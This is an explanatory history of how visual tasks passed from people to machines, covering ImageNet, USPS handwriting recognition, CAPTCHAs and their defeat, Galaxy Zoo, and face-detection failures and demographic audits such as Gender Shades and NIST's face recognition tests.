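The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet's makers typed the names of things into image search engines, and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more variety. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to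 check whether each picture showed the thing named. Several people voted on each picture, with more votes required for harder categories. Checking for a Burmese cat might take five votes, far more than checking for any cat. By August 2014 the collection had about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

So the computer's ability to see depended on people looking at a huge number of training pictures. People had to look at each picture only once, and any number of programs could then learn from the result.

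From 2010, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of its categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. PASCAL VOC, an established European contest, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. Entrants to the ImageNet contest received the labelled training pictures, then had to label at least 100,000 test pictures whose labels the organisers withheld. From 2012, the categories included 120 breeds of dog. When the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures themselves, they found five wrong labels.

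Each picture had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would be marked wrong if the label was "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. *Top-5 error* is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the five. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%, which is what one entry scored in 2014. The measure is also lenient towards a program that is unsure which of five terriers it is looking at, because it can name all five.

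These were the best results each year among entries that used only the contest's own training pictures:

| Year | Winning team | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
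| 2014 | Google | Convolutional network | 6.7% |

The last figure was close to what a trained person managed on the same pictures. The first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because the organisers replaced 321 of the categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. They kept the categories and test pictures fixed after that, so the fall from 16.4% to 6.7% reflects better programs.

Easier categories do not seem to explain the drop in error in 2012. That year's runner-up, a team from Tokyo using hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the test had evidently not become easier for the older methods.

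### What the 2012 network changed

The older entries worked in stages that people had designed separately. A typical one used a method called SIFT to summarise the directions of edges in many small patches, then converted the summaries into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Only the last stage, a classifier, learned from the contest's labels in the way AdaBoost did. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto gave their network the red, green and blue values of the pixels and trained all the layers together. Training could therefore change even a first-layer filter if it didn't help tell terriers apart.

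Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit is connected to all the units in the layer before. It had 60 million weights, or nearly 50 for every training picture, so overfitting was a danger. To reduce it, they made more training pictures by taking random crops and mirror images of the ones they had. They also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network trains on a picture, so that a unit can't rely on particular others to correct its mistakes. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reports a test on a closely related ImageNet network, in which adding two large, densely connected layers improved the results a lot with dropout and made them worse without it.

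The Toronto team also changed the function inside each unit. Older networks often used one that flattens out when the total is large, which leaves backpropagation almost no slope to follow, and the problem worsens with every layer. The Toronto network's function outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this function also predated the network, and that the network as a whole applied established ideas on a larger scale. The team trained the network on two graphics processors because it was too large for one.

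A contest compares whole systems, so it is hard to divide the credit among the data, the hardware and the design. Neither the data nor the basic design can have been enough alone, since every team had the same pictures and the design had been available for more than a decade. Convolutional networks had probably needed both more examples and more computing power than anyone had previously given them.

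Other researchers quickly adopted convolutional networks. Most entries used them in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The computer scientist Stan Birchfield spent 12 years writing a textbook on image analysis that came out in 2018. In the preface to its successor, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), he admits that by 2018 deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, had overtaken nearly all of the old methods.

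Finding objects remained harder than naming them. In the contest's detection task, a program had to draw a box around every instance of 200 kinds of object, some as small as ping-pong balls. Russakovsky and colleagues scored this by mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall and then over the kinds of object. The best score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, partly because of additional training pictures.

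### From labels to questions

A network trained for the contest could output only the 1,000 labels on its list. If a picture showed something else, the network still spread its probabilities over those labels. It could not answer a question such as "Is the dog on the sofa?" To add a label, someone had to collect pictures of the new thing and train the network again.

Models can also learn from the text that appears beside many pictures on the internet. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million such pairs. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, a user writes possible descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot". CLIP picks the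 one whose list is closest to the photograph's, so adding a label only requires writing another description.

A *multimodal model* writes its own answer. It is a large language model (a network trained to continue text) that also takes images as input. Language models split text into a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. A common design adds the image to this sequence in three steps.

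1. The program cuts the picture into small squares. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 576 of them.
2. An image network, often one trained like CLIP's, turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the squares around it.
3. A further layer converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for its text tokens.

The language model then receives the picture's tokens and the user's question, and produces an answer one token at a time. Its developers train it on captioned pictures and on questions about pictures, paired with good answers. Some developers train a single network on text and images from the start, but the picture still usually enters as a sequence of tokens.

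This design loses some detail before the language model runs. If the program shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 336, a house number 30 pixels wide ends up less than three pixels wide, and the model can't recover the number by reasoning. Many systems therefore cut large pictures into tiles and process each at higher resolution, which takes more tokens and computing.

The picture's tokens make some words more likely, but so does what the model has learned from text about which things usually appear together. If the picture is unclear, the model may describe a typical kitchen instead of the one in the photograph. A kettle that appears in the answer but not in the photograph is a false positive, like a face that Viola and Jones's detector found in a patch of wallpaper. Viola and Jones could raise the threshold on the score their detector gave each window, but a sentence about a kettle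 ordinarily comes with no score to which the user can apply a threshold.

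## Which image tasks passed from people to machines, and when?

Machines were reading mail long before neural networks could recognize a dog. Reading addresses on mail is an unusually well-documented case of a visual task passing from people to machines, because the US Postal Service (USPS) and its suppliers published figures on it for about three decades. Machines began reading some printed addresses in the 1960s and most handwritten ones about thirty years later, and people still read the rest.

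### The P-Picker

In January 1960 the electronics company Philco began work on a machine to read computer printouts. Hartley (2026) recalls in *Tales from the Vault Postal OCR System* that the engineers set it up to recognise one letter at a time. A moving spot of light scanned the page, and the machine turned the reflections into a grid of black and white values. Each position in the grid fed a resistor, which gave that position a weight. If the total current exceeded a threshold, the machine reported the letter. A convolutional filter also computes a weighted sum, but training sets its weights.

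The first letter the machine found was P, for Philco. Visiting Post Office officials asked whether it could also find an R, which is a P with an extra leg. Hartley worked out the new weights while the officials were in meetings, and the machine then found the R in a line of type without mistaking the P for it.

Philco later delivered 30 machines that read the city and state on machine-printed envelopes. According to Hartley, they sorted more than 4 billion pieces of mail in one year, more accurately than operators at keyboards. He gives no error rates and was describing his own project, so the comparison is hard to assess.

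People read nearly everything else. The standard letter sorter of the 1960s and 1970s needed 17 operators, who read and typed ZIP codes (American postcodes) for about 30,000 letters an hour, according to *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003), a USPS paper. By the end of 1984, the Postal Service had 252 optical readers, which did nearly four times as much work per person but still couldn't read most handwriting.

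### Software first, people second

USPS didn't wait for good handwriting software. In 1994 it opened the first of 55 remote encoding centres, where people typed in addresses from pictures of envelopes, and then it put software in front of them. Kingsley, in *Direct Testimony of Linda A. Kingsley*, described the route a letter took in late 1999:

1. A machine photographs the envelope. If the address is printed, an optical reader tries to read it.
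2. Pictures of handwritten addresses, and of printed ones that defeated the optical reader, go to a second program called the Remote Computer Reader. The letter itself gets a fluorescent tag on the back and waits.
3. If the second program fails too, the picture goes to a person at an encoding centre, who types the address.
4. The letter runs through a sorter again. The sorter reads the tag, looks up the answer and prints a barcode, which cheaper machines can read from then on.

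About 30 minutes passed between the two runs, according to a supplier's article in the trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology, so neither the software nor the typist had to keep up with a reader that scanned eight letters a second. USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* explains that the typist often saw what the software had read and only had to fill in the rest.

The handwriting program had a large advantage over a program that must read arbitrary text because it had a list of every valid address in the country. Associated Press' *Computers Try to Read Handwriting*, from February 1997, describes how it used the list. The program first found the address block, a step that alone had taken more than five years of research. It read the ZIP code, which gave the city and state. Next it read the street number, because digits are easier to read than names, and looked up every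 address in that ZIP code with that number. Then, for the street name, it counted the places where an upstroke became a downstroke, estimated the number of letters, and looked for a match among the few names still possible. The address list served as a limited form of the word knowledge that decided between H and A in Minsky and Papert's example.

The Postal Service's handwriting recognition program was not very good at first. When Associated Press staff addressed 20 envelopes by hand, it sorted only four. In a demonstration, it read a European 7, with a bar through the stem, as a 2, and mistook a small unclosed zero for a stray ink mark. But the 16 letters it couldn't sort would have gone to a typist, as they would have without the program. A program that fails on 80% of letters is still worth running if it usually detects its failures and someone is ready to handle them. *Postal Service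 tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) reports a claim by a marketing executive at one of the suppliers that the software saved at least $90 million in its first year in the field. A supplier's estimate may be inflated, but USPS kept buying upgrades.

### How fast the machines improved

Sources disagree about what share of handwritten addresses machines read before the rate began to rise. For 1997, *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* puts it below 2%, and Mayer, in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, puts it at 2%. The supplier's article in Mailing Systems Technology dates the 2% rate to 1995, while another article there, *The Postal Service Revolution*, dates it to 1996. But the Associated Press reported a rate of 10% to 14% in February 1997, and Down To Earth's *Smart decoder* reported up to 20% that April.

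Much of this gap may exist because the sources counted different things. In early 1997 the new software was running at only 34 of about 254 sites. If every site handled the same amount of handwriting and the software read 12% of it at those 34, the national rate would have been 34 ÷ 254 × 12%, or about 1.6%.

The figures for the next few years also conflict. The supplier's article gives 23% for 1997, once the software was running nationally, and 52% for 1998. The executive who spoke to Saldarini in February 1999 said 30% to 40%, and by July a USPS manager had given Mayer a figure of 53%. The executive may have been quoting an old figure. Nobody disputes that the rate rose from almost nothing to about half in two or three years.

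| | Handwritten addresses read by machine | Encoding centres | Staff | Images typed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 2% | 55 | 32,000 | 19 billion |
| 2003 | about 80% | 20 | 11,000 | 6 billion |
| 2014 | 98% | 1 | 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2024 | not given (99% of all addresses) | 1 | over 730 | about 0.8 billion |

The 1997 staffing and typing figures and the whole 2014 row come from *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (Govindaraju, 2016). Govindaraju's group at the University at Buffalo wrote much of the early software. The 2003 row comes from *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service*, which also gives a higher peak of 24 billion images a year. For 2024, USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* gives 2.3 million images a day, or about 840 million a year.

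The 99% at the bottom of the first column covers all addresses, including printed ones, so it can't be compared directly with the 53% for 1999. The handwriting figure seems to have stayed the same for years. Hot Air's *Where mail with illegible addresses goes to be read* (2013) and *The tech that the US Post Office gave us* (2025) both give nearly 98%, so either progress stopped for twelve years or people kept repeating an old number.

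Typing fell partly because software improved, but also because people sent fewer handwritten letters, as USPS acknowledges. A great deal of mail also never needed reading, because USPS gave discounts to businesses that printed their own barcodes. By late 1999, according to Kingsley, mailers had applied almost 71% of the barcodes on letters. Printing barcodes in advance is an example of Autor's first way round Polanyi's paradox, which is to simplify the surroundings. Canada Post seems to have gone further. The manager of a US encoding centre told The Postal Record (2022) that Canada Post representatives visited the centre and decided to make customers print their addresses instead.

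### Checking the reader

When the software can't read the address on a letter, a typist reads it from a picture in a few seconds, but a misread letter goes to the wrong place without a typist ever seeing the picture. USPS therefore tracked both the *encode rate*, which is the share of letters for which the software gives an answer, and the *error rate*, which is how often that answer is wrong. Nearly all the published figures are encode rates. An early version of the Buffalo system sorted 45% of handwritten mail with an error rate of 2%.

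In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju proposed measuring both how many answers a system gives and how many errors it makes. They planned to collect a million pictures of handwritten envelopes from at least 120 sites, so that the test would resemble the real mail. Counting answers requires only the pictures, but counting errors also requires the correct address for each one. Only people could supply those addresses, and they would do so for 100,000 of the pictures. Two people could work out the same address separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

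Even this left some cases unsettled, because some senders write ambiguous digits or addresses that don't exist. Addresses also change, so a test could mark a correct reading as wrong if the software and the people checking it used address lists from different months.

USPS set a dollar value on each improvement in the read rate and each reduction in errors, and paid suppliers only after they had demonstrated the gain. Few other visual tasks of the period had such a clearly defined right answer, or a customer with as much reason to measure accuracy.

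### The letters that are left

When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, USPS expected it to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind*. It was still running thirty years later and is now the only one of its kind. As software took over the easy letters, the images left for people became harder on average. A Tribune reporter who visited in about 2016 found that typists often finished an image in little more than a second. By 2022 they averaged 879 images an hour, or about four seconds each.

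By 2016 software could read about 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, so the centre took on packages as well. It also handled change-of-address mail and, later, customs forms. By 2022 its staff were also tagging images for AI systems.

A few envelopes don't carry enough information for a person or a machine to work out the address. The Postal Record describes one addressed to the yellow house across from the petrol station, next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the typist sent it to the post office for that ZIP code in the hope that someone there would know the house.

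About 75,000 of the 3 million letters that pass through Utah's distribution centre each day, or 2.5%, need a person to look at them, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* (2025).

### Proving you are human

While postal software was getting better at reading messy handwriting, websites were using CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep out automated programs. The usual kind in the early 2000s asked visitors to type a few distorted letters, on the assumption that software couldn't read them. *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*, from 2008, notes that machine learning had already defeated many of these tests, though some still worked.

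Microsoft researchers designed Asirra, a test meant to be harder for computers than recognising letters. It showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs from an animal adoption site and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. Elson, Douceur and colleagues report in *Asirra* that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected a computer to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision. Random guessing would pass a single test once in 4,096 tries, so the lower figure presumably depends on extra defences against repeated guessing.

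In 2008 Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, trained a program to tell cats from dogs by the colours and textures of the photographs, with no attempt to find ears or muzzles. It was right 82.7% of the time. To pass the test it had to classify all 12 photographs correctly, which gave it about a 10% chance (0.827¹²). Asirra's designers had put the chance for machine vision at 0.2%, which is what a program with 60% accuracy would achieve. A moderate improvement on single photographs, from 60% to 83%, therefore made a program about fifty times as likely to pass.

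Golle's program broke the Asirra test even though it was much worse than a person at recognising cats. A person who passes 99.6% of tests gets about 99.97% of photographs right. An attacker doesn't need to match that, because a program can fail and try again with almost no effort. Programs came close to human accuracy about six years later. In a contest that ended in early 2014, a convolutional network sorted photographs from the same collection with almost 99% accuracy, enough to pass about seven tests in eight. Microsoft closed Asirra that year.

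### People as a component

Other projects of the 2000s used the same human advantage to get work done. A programmer could send a picture to a stranger and treat the reply as the output of a function.

reCAPTCHA, which Luis von Ahn's group at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2007, made the visitor's effort useful. Two text-reading programs first went through a scanned book or newspaper. Words that they disagreed on went out to websites as CAPTCHAs, each paired with a word whose answer the system already had. If a visitor typed the known word correctly, the system counted the other answer as a vote. Von Ahn's group reported in 2008 that this gave the right word 99.1% of the time on a sample of old newspaper articles, while ordinary text-reading software managed 83.5%. In its first year visitors deciphered more than 440 million words. The routing was the post office's: software first,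 and people only for the leftovers.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and in 2012 began using it to show website visitors photographs of house numbers from Street View. At the end of 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a convolutional network that read whole house numbers. On a public test set, it got 96% of the numbers completely right. Google required 98% accuracy, about the level of its human operators. The network gave a confidence for each answer, and keeping only the answers confident enough to reach 98% accuracy still covered almost 96% of the pictures.

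The network had by then helped Google read close to 100 million house numbers, and the team estimated that the network could transcribe all the house numbers in France in under an hour. It also read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA's distorted text correctly 99.8% of the time, so the puzzle could no longer keep such programs out. In late 2014, Google moved from distorted text towards a tick-box backed up by picture puzzles. An automated attack soon solved about 71% of the picture puzzles, taking 19 seconds each.

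The *ESP game*, which von Ahn released in 2003, collected image labels from people who played for fun. Two strangers saw the same picture and typed words until they typed the same one. They couldn't communicate, so the easiest way to match was to describe the picture, and a match served as a check on the label. Once a word came up often enough, the game banned it for that picture, which pushed later players towards less obvious labels. About 13,600 people labelled nearly 294,000 pictures in the first four months. Fifteen judges reviewed a sample and said they would use 85% of the words to describe the pictures, and that fewer than 2% were unrelated. Google ran its own version of the game from 2006 to 2011. By 2013, Google was using a convolutional network to let people search their own unlabelled photographs.

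Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's makers used, opened in 2005 and paid people, often a few cents per task. Amazon marketed it as "artificial artificial intelligence". With repeated voting, ImageNet's makers measured an average precision of 99.7% across a sample of 80 categories. Mechanical Turk was used for many kinds of task, so there is no single date when machines took over from it. But programs trained on the workers' answers learned to label common objects without their help.

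### A million galaxies

In 2007 astronomers put pictures of nearly 900,000 galaxies from a telescope survey on a website called Galaxy Zoo and asked the public which were spirals and which were smooth ellipses. About 100,000 volunteers made more than 40 million classifications, and their combined votes agreed closely with professionals' judgement on the galaxies that both groups had looked at.

The volunteers were biased towards reporting that spiral galaxies turned anticlockwise. A real excess of anticlockwise spirals would have been a remarkable fact about the universe, but it would have reversed in mirror images. When the organisers showed the volunteers mirror images of some galaxies, the anticlockwise excess remained.

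Machines took on this task gradually. In 2010 Manda Banerji and colleagues trained a neural network on the volunteers' answers, and it agreed with them on more than 90% of galaxies. It relied on measurements from other software, such as colour and how light was spread across the galaxy. In 2015 Sander Dieleman and colleagues described a convolutional network that worked directly from the images. On most questions it matched the volunteers more than 99% of the time, but only for galaxies on which the volunteers largely agreed with one another. The rest had no list of correct answers like the post office's, and the closest substitute was the volunteers' split vote. Later versions of the project sent volunteers the galaxies most useful for training the network and left most galaxies to the network.

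Volunteers also noticed things the site hadn't asked about. Soon after the launch, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, saw a strange blob near one of the galaxies and asked what it was. It turned out to be gas lit up by a galaxy's once-bright centre, a kind of object astronomers barely knew. The site had no button for reporting it, and a network trained to answer the site's questions would have classified the galaxy without flagging the blob.

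### Into cameras and photo albums

Consumers first encountered automatic vision in their cameras. Nikon's *The New Face of Photography* (March 2005) announced compact cameras that found up to three faces and focused on the closest. The feature worked only in portrait mode. Brackets marked the faces on the screen and turned green once the camera had focused, so the photographer could spot a mistake before taking the picture. Nikon published no figures for how often such mistakes occurred.

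Software for photo collections came next. By 2008 Google's Picasa could group pictures that seemed to show the same person and prompt the user for a name, and Street View was blurring faces automatically. Facebook began suggesting whom to tag in late 2010. These products dealt only with faces. Automatic labels for other subjects reached a mass audience in May 2015, when Google Photos and Flickr began sorting users' pictures by what was in them, with some notorious mistakes.

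Cameras could find faces ten years before photo albums could find pictures of beaches. Machines learned these tasks in order of difficulty, first finding a single kind of thing, then telling one person from another, then naming thousands of kinds of things.

### What the transfers had in common

Most of these tasks were narrow. A postal reader chose among known addresses, and a camera looked for one kind of object. Each task involved many images, so even a small saving per image was worth money. Someone could check a sample of the answers. A typical mistake delayed a letter or blurred a photograph, and a person was usually available to do what the machine couldn't.

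The post office is evidence that these features alone were not enough to move a task to machines. Handwritten mail had all of them in 1965. The volume was enormous, the answers were as checkable as they ever became, and thousands of people were already reading the envelopes. People kept reading handwriting for another thirty years because nobody had software that could. The bubble-chamber photographs at CERN had most of the same features, but machine vision never took over the search for interesting ones. Physicists instead moved to detectors that recorded particles electronically, so there were no more photographs to search.

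These features lower the accuracy at which a machine becomes worth using. Postal software was useful even while it failed on most handwriting, because a typist handled what it could not read. Golle's program was a threat at a 10% pass rate because it could retry without penalty. Google wanted 98% accuracy for house numbers because a wrong number on a map misleads people and nobody checks each one. These figures measure different things, but in each case the accuracy needed depended on what happened after a failure.

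Driverless taxis are an exception to this pattern. Driving is a broad task, failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal, and no one can correct the error afterward. Machines have still taken over the task in some cities. Paid public rides with no one at the wheel began about a decade after Google's first experiments, and developers made perception easier with detailed maps and lasers that measure distance directly. Evidently a task doesn't have to be narrow, nor its mistakes minor, for machines to take it over, but a task that meets neither condition has to wait for a much better machine.

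Nearly all of these examples are tasks that machines did take over, and much of the evidence comes from the organisations that automated them. One supplier, for example, wrote an article about a read rate that rose from 2% to 89%. Few companies publish accounts of narrow, high-volume tasks that they tried to automate and then handed back to people, so these features may be just as common among the failures.

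## What mistakes did the early deployed systems make?

Few companies published error rates for the vision software they released, but Google did for the program that blurs faces and number plates in Street View. In *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View*, Frome, Cheung and colleagues (2009) reported that even the best face detectors of the time, used alone, missed more of the faces in Street View's pictures than Google could accept. They also noted that some researchers already considered face detection a solved problem. Google's own system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of the faces and 94% to 96% of the number plates.

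Faces are harder to detect in street photographs than in the pictures Viola and Jones used to test their detector. People on a pavement look at their phones, turn away, stand in shadow or pass behind a lamp post, and many of their faces are only a few pixels wide. Number plates were probably easier to detect because they are flat and come in a few standard shapes.

### Blurring too much

Google had good reason to prefer false alarms to misses, because a missed face exposes a stranger who never agreed to appear on the internet, while a false alarm blurs a patch of wall. Google therefore set its first detector to a low threshold, which gave high recall and low precision. A second program then discarded some of the false alarms, using information about street scenes that the first lacked. As in Viola and Jones's cascade, the second stage could not recover a face that the first had missed.

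In exchange, Google's system blurred some pixels unnecessarily. An invented example shows why Google could accept this. Suppose a street panorama of 10 million pixels contains two faces, and the system blurs both, along with 20 other patches of 50 by 50 pixels. Its precision is only 2 ÷ 22, or 9%, but the 20 mistakes cover just 50,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the picture, and most viewers would never notice them. The same precision would be a much bigger problem if a person had to investigate every report, as with software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms.

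Some false alarms were conspicuous anyway. In 2016 Street View users found a cow by the river in Cambridge with its face carefully blurred.

The misses were more serious. At 89% recall, the system left 110,000 of every million faces visible. Google caught some of these by letting people report them, but only when someone came across the picture and took the time to report it.

### Cameras that failed some of their owners

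Street View's figures average over everyone in the street, so they can't show whether the system missed some kinds of people more than others. Owners of consumer cameras raised that question in 2009.

Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother bought their mother a Nikon Coolpix S630 for Mother's Day. Whenever they photographed each other smiling, the camera displayed the message "Did someone blink?" even though nobody had. The messages stopped only when Wang's brother opened his eyes so wide that he looked "bug-eyed". According to Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?*, an eye might be only a few pixels wide in the reduced image that such a camera analyses, so the software could not distinguish a narrow eye from a half-closed one. Its designers had to choose between missing half-blinks and giving false alarms for people with narrow eyes. Nikon did not answer the magazine's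 questions about the design, but said it was working on the feature's accuracy.

In December 2009, Wanda and Desi, colleagues at a Texas dealership, posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard computer whose webcam was supposed to follow the user's face. The webcam panned and zoomed to follow Wanda, who is white, but stopped moving when Desi, who is black, came into the frame. Time reported that the video had almost 2 million views within weeks.

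In The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam*, a company representative blames the lighting. The representative explains that the software used "standard algorithms" to measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that it might struggle when too little light fell on the face from the front. These contrasts are almost exactly the first two features that AdaBoost chose for Viola and Jones's detector. Viola and Jones had also reported failures on faces darkened by strong backlighting. HP may well have been using their detector or a descendant of it.

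Two magazines confirmed that changing the camera's settings helped, which supports HP's account. But a rival company, Sensible Vision, told Time that its own software easily found Desi's face in the YouTube video. If so, the picture contained enough detail for some programs, and the light can't have been the whole explanation. Sensible Vision had a product to promote, though, and HP's program may have used a coarser image than the one on YouTube.

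The engineers whom Time consulted also disagreed about training pictures. One warned that adding more varied examples could make a detector miss some faces it had previously detected while detecting others it had missed. Another said that a racially inclusive training set wouldn't help if the hardware couldn't capture the necessary detail.

Even if dim light caused the webcam's failure, skin tone could still have mattered, because dark skin reflects less light than pale skin. A dim office may leave enough contrast on a pale face but too little on a dark one. A manufacturer that tested the webcam only on pale-skinned staff would conclude that it worked well in dim offices. HP declined to comment on how it had tested the product.

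The video proves that the error could happen, and Wang's photographs do the same for the Nikon, but neither shows how often it happened. Nobody counted the black users the webcam tracked successfully or the white users it lost, and people rarely post videos of a webcam working. Time tried two Sony cameras and found that they also tended to miss people with dark complexions, so the fault was evidently not confined to one manufacturer, but the magazine published no counts. To compare error rates, someone had to collect pictures of many people, record each person's group, and run the same software on all the pictures.

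### Counting errors by group

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They first found that, in two existing collections of test pictures, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. They then built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had relatively many women and their populations lay towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

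In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
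| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the test but between 61% and 72% of the errors. The test photographs were well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, so *Gender Shades* argues that the error rates would probably be higher on everyday photographs.

An overall error rate is the average of the group error rates, weighted by the size of each group:

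overall error = (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2) + …

The overall error rate therefore depends on who is in the test. The older collection was 79.6% lighter-skinned people. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of it, and darker-skinned women only 4.4%. If Microsoft's error rate for each group had stayed the same on that collection, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, even though the product would still have misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

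### Why did the errors fall where they did?

Photo quality was one possible explanation. Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African parliaments, which included most of the darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa's 437 portraits, which were consistent in lighting and pose and included both skin groups. The pattern persisted, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else in that set.

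Some of the South African groups were small. Only about 27 portraits showed lighter-skinned women, and a program with a true error rate of 10% would have about a one in seventeen chance of getting them all right. The group of about 154 darker-skinned women is large enough to make the high error rate for them convincing.

Skin colour alone doesn't explain the results either. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* suggests that dark skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training pictures. None of the three companies had disclosed its training pictures, so outsiders couldn't check this.

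Only IBM's product returned a confidence score with its answer, while the other two returned just "male" or "female". IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a customer could at least have sent the low-scoring cases to a person.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on the same portraits. Such quick improvement strongly suggests that the task was possible for these faces, though by then the companies knew how they would be tested.

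### Matching faces

Newspapers and campaigners often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A gender classifier looks at one picture and chooses between two labels. A face recognition program turns each of two pictures into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and reports that the pictures show the same person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected to this confusion and measured recognition directly.

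Grother and colleagues ran a far larger study than any before it, testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. A false positive here means matching photographs of two different people, and a false negative means failing to match two photographs of the same person.

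False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In the good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many for women as for men, and rates were also higher for children and old people. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

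A fairly modest difference in how the algorithm scores faces can produce a hundredfold difference in the rate of false matches. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it. If the scores for another group run one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only three above that group's average, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it, more than 40 times as many. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but the program would then fail to match more pictures of the same person, in every group.

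Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies that adjusted the threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates and then compared only false negatives. Such studies can't detect differences in false positive rates, which are larger than the differences in false negative rates.

Which groups had higher error rates also depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, black people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photographs, which were taken in a hurry, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others.

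Grother and colleagues did not try to establish the causes, but they reported one strong clue. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white ones, probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with running results, now says that false negatives depend heavily on image quality, which suffers when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes pale skin. False positives occur even in excellent pictures, and may arise because the training data contained too few people from the affected group. Lighting and training data, which were treated as rival explanations in the webcam dispute, can therefore both matter.

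### What the averages of 189 algorithms left out

The 2019 study also provoked a dispute. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups, and concludes that face recognition works much better across groups than people had been told. The association represents security companies, but the finding it quoted was real. Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives between groups for some of the algorithms submitted for searching large databases. One of these, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate they had tested.

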